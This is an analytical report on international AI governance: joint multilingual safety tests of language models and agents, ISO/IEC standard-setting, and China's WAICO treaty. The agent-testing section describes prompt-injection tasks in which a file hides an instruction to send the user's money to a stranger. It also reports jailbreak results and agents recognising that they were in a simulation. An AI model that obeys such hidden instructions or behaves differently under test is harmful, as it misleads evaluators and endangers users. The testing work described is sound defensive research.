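The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint exercise in time for the launch, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Singapore then led a larger exercise to find out whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every network member except the United States as a participant.

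Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

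Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Unexpectedly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

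The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For example, the model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It explained what the test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer, but the human reviewer thought it helped someone violate the man's privacy.

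Canada's reviewers found a legal problem with a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, because that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A common test of harm has to use some country's law. Countries that each apply their own law keep control over what counts as harmful, but their results are harder to compare.

### Testing agents

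The next exercise dealt with AI agents, which use tools such as email or a payment system to carry out tasks. Britain led the part on cybersecurity and Singapore the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) again does not list the United States among the participants.

For Singapore's part of the testing, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group tested for carelessness, for instance by asking the agent to post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

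A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. These low scores are only partly a sign of danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, if it could not use the tools. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more competent agent might do better on the harmless tasks but cause more damage on the criminal ones. Each result came from a single run. Occasionally an agent recognized that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour a poor guide to what it would do in a real office.

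Two AI graders assessed the agents' actions. They disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin. The humans also sometimes disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

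Seah and colleagues were mainly studying how to test agents. They found that evaluators need to settle ambiguous cases in advance and have people check translations, including those of the tools' code. They did not intend these scores to be used to approve or ban a model, and no regulator could sensibly use them that way.

The work was unevenly divided. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), an analysis of all three exercises, found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent test, translated and reviewed answers, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the test's design, only Kenya's did not run any models. Its staff gained experience, but Kenya would still depend on a foreign institute to repeat the test.

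### What the evaluators agree on

After San Diego, the members published eight practices on which they agree. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. In short, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
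- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

This advice is sensible and uncontroversial. They left open five harder questions: whether an evaluator should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm, what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

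The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance document. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities.

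Three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for being as open as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The network will turn next to best practices for testing agents.

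### Cooperation without authority

The French question is awkward for the network because no member has to base any decision on a joint test. This has also made cooperation fairly easy, since the institutes share methods while each country makes its own decisions. As in the standards game, no member gains much by secretly using a different method.

Members can still compete over whose method becomes the common one. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (NIST, 2026) noted that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The guidance completed in Seoul is also meant to complement a NIST document. The United States has thus influenced the common method without accepting any obligation or appearing among the participants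 in the last two joint tests.

NIST said openly that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that its participation was meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, if less openly. But the aim of countering authoritarian influence makes it hard to imagine the network inviting China while the United States is a member. This may not matter much for sharing methods, since Chinese evaluators can read the published guidance and download the testing software that Singapore used.

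The drawback of leaving decisions to each member is that the network cannot make any of them act when a test finds something dangerous. Suppose the British institute discovers that a new American model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the network's rules, the institute did not have to test the model and does not have to tell Kenya or Japan. The US government has no duty to delay the model's release. The EU can act within its own market under the AI Act, but that power comes from European law and does not extend to the other members.

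In terms of the restraint game, better tests make a breach easier to detect, but they deter nobody because a party that commits a breach loses nothing. Some researchers want to build an international agency out of the network, which would require its members to give it the authority they have so far kept for themselves.

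## Bodies that write technical standards

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Two non-governmental organizations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Governments do not sign or ratify its standards, which are voluntary, like the International Network's guidance. Some nevertheless shape what companies must do, even in countries that had no part in writing them.

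### From proposal to publication

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, one for each country. A participating member has to vote and contribute to the work, while an observer may attend and comment. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their joint directives:

1. Proposal: a national body, or a partner organization such as the OECD, suggests a standard and nominates a project leader. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least five must promise experts.
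2. Drafting: a working group writes the text. National bodies appoint most of its experts, who act in a personal capacity.
3. Committee comments: members usually have eight weeks to comment on a draft. The chair decides when there is consensus, which does not require unanimity.
4. Enquiry: every national body in ISO and IEC, including those outside SC 42, may vote on the draft over 12 weeks.
5. Approval: if the experts make technical changes after the enquiry, a second vote normally follows. Publication should take no more than six weeks after the last vote.

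ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organizations should manage AI, went through an earlier version of this procedure. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, accepted a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project that October. The British public could comment on the enquiry draft until 2 January 2023. The final draft is dated 22 September 2023, and the standard came out on 18 December. The project took about 35 months to reach the final vote. Under the current directives, a project lapses if it has not reached that vote within 36 months, although it can get one extension of up to a year.

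Under the standard, an organization plans how it will use AI responsibly, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) notes that the standard applies to organizations of any size that provide or use AI. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays would have to decide who is responsible for it and how to deal with its errors, but the standard does not set a limit on errors.

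### Counting the votes

A draft passes the enquiry or the final vote if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments do not count.

SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025. Suppose 28 of them vote for a draft, 12 vote against and 9 abstain. Support among participating members is 28 out of 40 votes, or 70%, which is enough. But another 20 national bodies also vote, 15 for and 5 against. That makes 17 votes against out of 60, or 28%, which is too many, so the draft fails.

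Now suppose that three of the participating members that voted against the draft gave no technical comments. Their votes are not counted, which leaves 14 against out of 57, or just under 25%, and the draft passes. A country that opposes a draft for political reasons therefore needs someone who can object to it in technical terms.

Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States, and no country has a veto. A rejected draft can still pass later. In September 2007, national bodies rejected ISO/IEC 29500, a file format for office documents that Microsoft had developed. After a meeting to deal with the comments, they had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, Quality Digest reported.

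### National bodies, governments and companies

China's national standards body is a government agency, while the American one, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit. INCITS, another American standards organization, runs the committee that prepares the country's positions for SC 42. Most of the committee's participants are companies. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists Amazon, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia as participants, along with federal agencies such as the State Department and the National Security Agency. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, also takes part, as does Futurewei, the American research arm of China's Huawei. INCITS's *AI* shows that the committee's officers in 2024 came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a smaller firm, CertientAI.

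A company can influence a standard by helping decide its country's vote and by supplying experts to the working group. A multinational can do this in several countries at once.

The ITU is a UN agency whose members are governments. Companies and universities can join its standards work and help draft texts, but only governments can vote. This suits a country with an active ministry and few AI companies. The ITU's AI work includes testing. Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 workshop that built on benchmarking by one of its study groups.

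Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, also have national standards bodies as members. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, whose tasks now include writing standards to support the EU AI Act. Experts apply to join it through their national bodies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The committee looks much like SC 42, but its standards are directly linked to a law.

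### How a voluntary standard gains force

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the Commission's request, that turns such requirements into detailed steps. Once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but that is usually slower and riskier.

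The first of these for the AI Act, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics and is now also a European standard, but it is not listed in the Official Journal, so it does not give a company the same legal benefit.

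The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that made the change, names the delay as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. To save time, CEN and CENELEC had decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on some drafts if the enquiry went well, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

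A standard can also gain force through purchasing. If a health ministry accepts bids only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard is compulsory for anyone who wants the contract. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published a companion standard for the firms that audit companies and issue these certificates, which should make them more reliable. National adoption also helps, because it gives lawmakers and buyers a local text to cite. Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in February 2024, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025), and Canada has also adopted it unchanged.

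The third route is trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' purpose. In 2002 Peru won a case under this rule against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species although a voluntary international food standard allowed it for others. A country that wrote its own rules for AI in medical scanners could face a similar complaint if it ignored an ISO/IEC standard on the subject.

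The rule is limited to goods, so it covers a scanner more clearly than a chatbot that people use online. A government can also argue that a standard does not protect its people well enough. Rulings are harder to enforce because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019.

None of these routes takes away a state's legal sovereignty, since each government passed its own laws and accepted the WTO agreement. But governments accepted that agreement long before the AI standards existed, and their parliaments may never discuss the standards. As with majority voting in the EU, governments have consented to a procedure without knowing what it will produce. A government that wants to influence the standards has to send experts to the working group years before there is a law to debate.

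Even reading the finished standards costs money, because standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling them, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out. The paper also argues that small companies and campaign groups in Europe have too little say in writing standards, and that they may have even less when JTC 21 adopts ISO/IEC texts written by experts from around the world. After receiving a similar complaint, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more transparency in how the AI Act's standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

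### Who writes the standards

Membership of SC 42 has grown from 22 participating members and 14 observers early on to 49 and 26. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) puts the share of developing countries at about a third. More than 800 experts contribute, and around 250 people attend each full meeting, half of them online. The plan names the people who run the work but does not break attendance down by country.

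| Country | Posts leading SC 42's working groups, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 3 |
| Japan, United Kingdom, United States | 2 each |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

China and South Africa hold one each of these fifteen posts, and rich countries hold the other thirteen. The United States also provides the committee's chair, and ANSI runs its secretariat. Both must set national positions aside, and the chair has no vote. But the chair judges whether there is consensus, and the secretariat nominates the next chair. Wael William Diab has chaired the committee since its creation, and his term ends in 2027.

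Project editors, who revise the drafts, came from a different mix of countries. Of the 11 editing posts that SC 42 renewed in October 2020, Britain held four, France and Germany two each, China, India and Japan one each, and the United States none. So although the United States has the most influence over how SC 42 runs, other countries have done much of the writing.

### American, Chinese and European strategies

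In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told American officials to use their position in standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. At home, however, the government's own standards agency, NIST, has lost influence. Tanner and colleagues note that a June 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models gave NIST only a consultative role. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, still has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, so it has experience to draw on when writing standards.

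China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, supports work through the ITU, ISO and IEC. That November, Chengdu hosted the yearly meeting of SC 42's parent committee. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organizations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating AI models. If many accept, Chinese methods could spread before any formal vote on a standard.

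The EU can rely on its market, because a company that wants to sell a high-risk system there has good reason to follow the harmonised standards, wherever it is based. Europeans also work in SC 42 and adopt its texts where these suit them, but they will write their own when the law calls for something different, as they did with EN 18286.

Countries also have a reputational reason to join. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates countries partly on whether they are participating members of SC 42, although a participating member can contribute very little.

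### Neutral coordination or an advantage for the first mover

Engineers often present standards as neutral coordination, and the drafting process partly supports that view. A draft needs broad agreement, and American and Chinese experts work together in SC 42 while their governments back rival institutions elsewhere. For a shared vocabulary or data format, getting everyone to use the same one matters more than who proposed it.

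Those who take part early in writing a standard gain an advantage. The directives urge whoever proposes a standard to supply a first draft, so everyone else starts by amending that text. A company that already works as the draft describes has little to change, while its competitors may have to reorganize. Countries that join later also inherit the earlier definitions.

The two-thirds rule prevents a first mover from forcing a text through. The nationality of officers does not prove that any standard favours their countries. The advantage of moving first probably matters most where a standard sets how much testing is enough, because that determines who has to spend money.

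### Frontier models

SC 42 had published 40 standards and related documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more, including some on reporting AI incidents and on risks from generative AI. Very little of this deals with frontier risk. In their long-term plans, one working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" and another lists a document on testing systems that keep learning after release, both five years or more away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

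A frontier developer can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the company manages AI but does not establish that a particular model is safe. The EU deals with the most capable models mainly through its code of practice, much of which also concerns management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part that requires developers to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risks. Such rules could become an international standard fairly easily, since they resemble the standards ISO and IEC already publish for other industries.

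Tests are much harder to standardize. Two laboratories that follow the same standard should get similar results, but an AI agent's score can change with its tools, its instructions and the time it has. Models can also memorize a published test, and questions about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish. A standard that takes four years to write could describe models that nobody uses any more. Even with a reliable test, governments would still have to make the non-technical decision of which score is too dangerous.

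*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses the argument that government AI institutes could write standards faster than ISO and IEC, though other countries might see those standards as less legitimate. A committee could combine the institutes' speed with the legitimacy of ISO and IEC under the directives, which let it adopt a document that an outside organization has already published when the market urgently needs one. The document becomes a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full standard. SC 42 could adopt the International Network's testing guidance this way, and China, which is not in the network, would then have a vote on it.

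## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China takes part in the standards committees in Geneva but does not belong to the network of government evaluators or to the OECD's partnership. WAICO, which China founded with 28 other states in July 2026, is open to any state and works mainly on development. Unlike most AI bodies, it has its own treaty, under which members can outvote one another. This voting rule is a little surprising, given how much weight China puts on national sovereignty.

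### From the 2023 initiative to the signing

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China asked for a larger role for developing countries, opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and said AI should stay under human control. China also supported talks within the UN on a new institution to govern AI.

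The World AI Cooperation Organization is outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). He also presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose thirteen points cover subjects such as safety, data centres and sustainable development. In that plan, China still called the UN the "main channel" for global governance (Basu, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, 2026).

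Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A year later the emphasis had moved to practical help. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists capacity-building first among the priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

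After the first 29 states had signed on 16 July 2026, eight more did so on 30 and 31 July, Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC lists all 37, counting Russia as Asian:

| Region | Members in August 2026 (later signatories in italics) |
|---|---|
| Asia | *Brunei*, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, *Iran*, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, *Vietnam* |
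| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, *Sudan*, *Tanzania*, *Togo*, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, *Dominica*, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, *Georgia*, Serbia |

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's population. The share is more accurately about 40%, and more than two in five of those people live in China. The 38th member had joined by November. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that, according to a Chinese official, China hopes for many more members, mostly from the developing world.

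The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), so two more were needed. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership in August and that the foreign ministry still described it as an organization in preparation three days after the vote.

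The title of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) repeats China's claim that the World AI Cooperation Organization is the first of its kind. The claim is fair if such an organization must have its own treaty, which the older Global Partnership on AI lacks.

### The founding agreement

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement's main articles. They provide for the following:

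- Purposes (Article 2): to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation under non-discriminatory conditions, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with risks together.
- Functions (Article 3): to match supply with demand among members, build capacity, coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source work, and cooperate with the UN and other organizations. Only civilian AI is covered.
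- Organs (Articles 5 and 6): a Council of all members makes decisions and elects a chairperson, with regard to geographical balance. A Secretariat carries the decisions out.
- Decisions (Article 7): two-thirds of the members must be present. They try to reach consensus and, if every effort fails, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting.
- Money (Article 9): members pay yearly contributions, and the Council may accept other funds.
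- Entry (Article 10): any state may apply, and the Council approves applications.
- Withdrawal (Article 17): a member must give at least a year's written notice.

The Council can also create working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. An observer could follow WAICO's work without paying contributions or accepting the agreement, which might suit a government that is curious about the organization but wary of China.

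Any state can apply to join WAICO, with no test of values or technical ability, but applicants need the Council's approval. If the usual voting rule applies to admissions, a single hostile member cannot keep a country out, although it can in the Global Partnership. WAICO is therefore easier to join than the Global Partnership, so joining it is weak evidence of what a government intends to do with AI.

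The agreement settles how members will divide the cost of running WAICO, but not how large that cost will be. The Council will set each member's share using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may take the country's level of development into account. The Union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Magliveras sees no obvious reason for choosing this model.

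WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn fees from its projects. The Council has to approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organization's purposes. That is a sensible safeguard, but a Chinese AI company could still become a large donor to a body that helps governments choose AI systems.

### What a majority can decide

The voting rule allows fewer than half of the members to pass a decision. At least two-thirds of the 38 members must attend, which means 26. If exactly 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes are enough.

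| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives the first figure in the last column as one and the second as 13, but two-thirds of two is more than one and two-thirds of 20 is more than 13. A single vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained. His worry about the early months is still reasonable, because once three states have ratified, two of them could set the organization's financial rules and make other decisions that shape it for everyone who joins later.

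A majority can bind a member on the organization's internal matters. A government that votes against the budget still owes its share, and leaving the organization does not cancel what it already owes. The same rule applies to China, which has one vote and no veto. The other members would probably hesitate to outvote China because it hosts the organization, but the voting rule allows it.

It is much less clear that the Council could impose AI rules on a member that voted against them. Magliveras thinks WAICO might issue legally binding principles without needing another treaty, but the functions he describes give this little support, because they consist of coordinating policy, building consensus and sharing good practice. An international organization normally has only the powers that its members gave it, explicitly or by clear implication. The UN General Assembly's budget decisions, for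 example, bind every member, while most of its other resolutions are recommendations. WAICO's guidelines on AI would probably be recommendations too.

WAICO's majority voting is compatible with its members' legal sovereignty, at least on paper. Each member has agreed to the procedure and can leave after a year, and an outvoted member mainly risks losing money and influence over the work programme. WAICO members delegate a little more authority than governments do in the UN dialogue and far less than EU countries do.

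### What China means by respect for sovereignty

The Chinese doctrine is older than the current AI boom. In the 1990s, as Basu recounts, American diplomats promoted an open internet that companies and campaigners would help govern. China was wary of this and built a system to censor foreign websites. It later defended such controls in international talks as "cyber sovereignty", the claim that each state may govern the internet on its own territory.

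China took the idea further in its position paper of July 2026. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) presents respect for "digital sovereignty" as a new principle that follows cyber sovereignty. According to Xinhua's summary, a state may choose its own AI technologies, products and services as well as its own path of development, and nobody should force it to take sides. *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (Henan government, 2026) quotes another passage, in which China opposes "small-circle governance" and rules that one country imposes on others.

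China now treats the freedom to buy digital technology as part of sovereignty. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) opens by complaining that someone has "deliberately severed" supply chains for this technology. The complaint is clearly aimed at the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips. Many governments that have no quarrel with Washington may sympathize, since they could lose a model or a chip supplier through a decision they had no part in.

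However, a decision not to export is also an exercise of sovereignty, and China may want to make the same decision itself. Chatham House notes that Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download their models' weights. The principle of free choice does not give a buyer the right to be supplied. If China restricted downloads, countries that rely on Chinese models would lose some control over their technology, even though they would keep every protection against interference.

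Respect for sovereignty also covers values. A commentator quoted by the Henan government accepts that AI must address "universal technical risks" but objects to a "singular ideological template" for how models should behave. The objection has some force, because developers in one or two countries decide what most models will discuss. But Chinese models also have political limits. Basu suggests that a Chinese model might suppress material on the right to protest wherever people use it. Governments without the engineers to retrain an open-weight model have to accept the developer's choices.

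### The BRICS statement

Less than three weeks before Li's proposal, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued a statement on governing AI at a summit in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN at the centre of global governance, defended each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws, and asked for help building capacity in developing countries. WAICO shares these themes, and Magliveras mentions a suggestion that it grew out of BRICS.

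WAICO's membership only partly fits that theory. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa belong to both BRICS and WAICO. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are in BRICS but were not among WAICO's 37 members in August. BRICS leaders had also issued a declaration, but it does not commit any country to a budget or a headquarters in Shanghai.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Central Asian states, uses the wording closest to WAICO's. Its members agree to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" while respecting national sovereignty, according to a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. WAICO's Article 3 lists the same three things. China's diplomats have therefore found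 support for much the same programme in more than one forum, including some where India has a seat.

### Training, matching and open models

China has made the most definite offer so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all of these roughly 1,000 places a year went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27, which could make a difference to a ministry in Lesotho but hardly to Indonesia. However, countries may not need to join WAICO to benefit, because China plans to offer the places through centres linked to other groups, such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

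Xi also announced regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. On 17 July, a day after the signing, Chinese government departments published an action plan on international cooperation that covers data, computing power, open-source software and training, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly brings together work that China was already doing with individual countries. Examples include a centre in Shanghai for BRICS countries and another that China runs with Laos.

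The plan to match supply with demand is newer. Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants software that reads chest X-rays in clinics without a radiologist. It could describe its needs to WAICO, and developers in other member states could offer a product. This would save a small ministry a lot of searching. But the United States, Japan and the EU countries are not members, so most offers of advanced systems would probably come from China. Zambia would need independent advice to judge these offers, which is a reason for WAICO to train officials before connecting them with sellers.

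Open-weight models are China's strongest attraction. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models. By August, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to a newspaper report that Chatham House cites.

But nobody has to join WAICO to use these models. A hospital in Peru can download Qwen even though Peru is not a member. Members could gain things in limited supply, such as computing time and experts who can install and maintain a model. So far China has promised more on training than on computing power, and the agreement sets aside no fixed amount for either.

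The last part of the programme is support for the UN. WAICO is meant to help carry out the Global Digital Compact and bring AI governance closer to the UN's own process. António Guterres, who attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. He also said that no handful of countries or companies could govern AI. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, though it is not a UN body.

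### Safety and frontier risk

One of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI's risks together and promote safe, secure and trustworthy systems. The functions Magliveras lists do not specifically include testing models before release, reporting accidents or inspecting developers. Members could agree on safety tests when they coordinate technical standards, but no article requires them to try.

Chinese leaders talk about severe risk. At the conference Xi called for technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and China has said that AI must remain under human control. Chatham House reads the demand for human control as opposition to a superintelligent system that trains itself and escapes its makers. It adds that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. This second point matters more for politics than for safety, because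 a party that wants to stay in charge also has a reason to fear a system nobody can control.

WAICO could not host the restraint agreement described earlier, because China is its only member with developers close to the frontier. Members such as Ethiopia and Serbia have no near-frontier models to hold back, and the United States is not a member.

WAICO could help make the models its members use safer. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more prone to jailbreaks and other safety failures than comparable Western ones. This is serious for open-weight models because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. If WAICO's members asked for test results before adopting a model, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to improve their safeguards. Kenya could contribute its experience from the International Network's joint tests. But the governments that most need Chinese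 technology are in the weakest position to insist on test results.

### Why governments joined, and why India may have stayed out

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that he appreciated China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution for AI. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC) is a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, and six of its members are in WAICO. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC hopes for balanced rules that also serve countries still "building their own digital capacity". Belarus's state press, in SB News' *Development under control*, instead presents membership as a step towards fair control of AI for human safety.

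Official statements of this kind rarely give a government's full motives. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba all face Western sanctions or export controls, so a Chinese supplier and a forum without the United States obviously appeal to them. Other members have more choice, but Blablová thinks America's quickly changing rules on foreign access to its models may have made China look like the more predictable partner.

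Many members have not chosen a side. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership, Kenya belongs to the International Network, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Basu argues that developing countries generally want to work with China, the EU and the United States at the same time. Signing WAICO's agreement was an easy way to do that, since a signatory has no obligations until it has ratified the agreement and the agreement is in force. The number of ratifications over the next year will be better evidence than the signatures of how much these governments want the organization.

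India is the most important developing country outside WAICO. Its reasons have to be inferred, but it probably doesn't object mainly on principle, because it accepted similar language on sovereignty and development in BRICS. It has an unresolved border dispute with China, in which soldiers on both sides died in 2020. India also wants to lead the developing world on AI itself. It helped found the Global Partnership, co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the meeting in New Delhi where 90 countries endorsed a declaration, five months before the signing in Shanghai. Joining an organization designed and hosted by China would have weakened India's claim to leadership.

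### A voice for developing countries, or support for China

China's supporters, including the Chinese and foreign experts in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026), describe WAICO as a voice for countries that others have left out. Its membership and voting rule partly support this description. WAICO has thirteen African members, compared with one in the Global Partnership, and its voting rule would let developing countries outvote China if they worked together.

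Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state", China. Members have equal votes but not equal numbers of engineers or lawyers. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. An early sign will be whether the Council appoints people from several countries to senior posts and lets members other than China write first drafts. In ISO and IEC, writing first drafts gave early movers an advantage.

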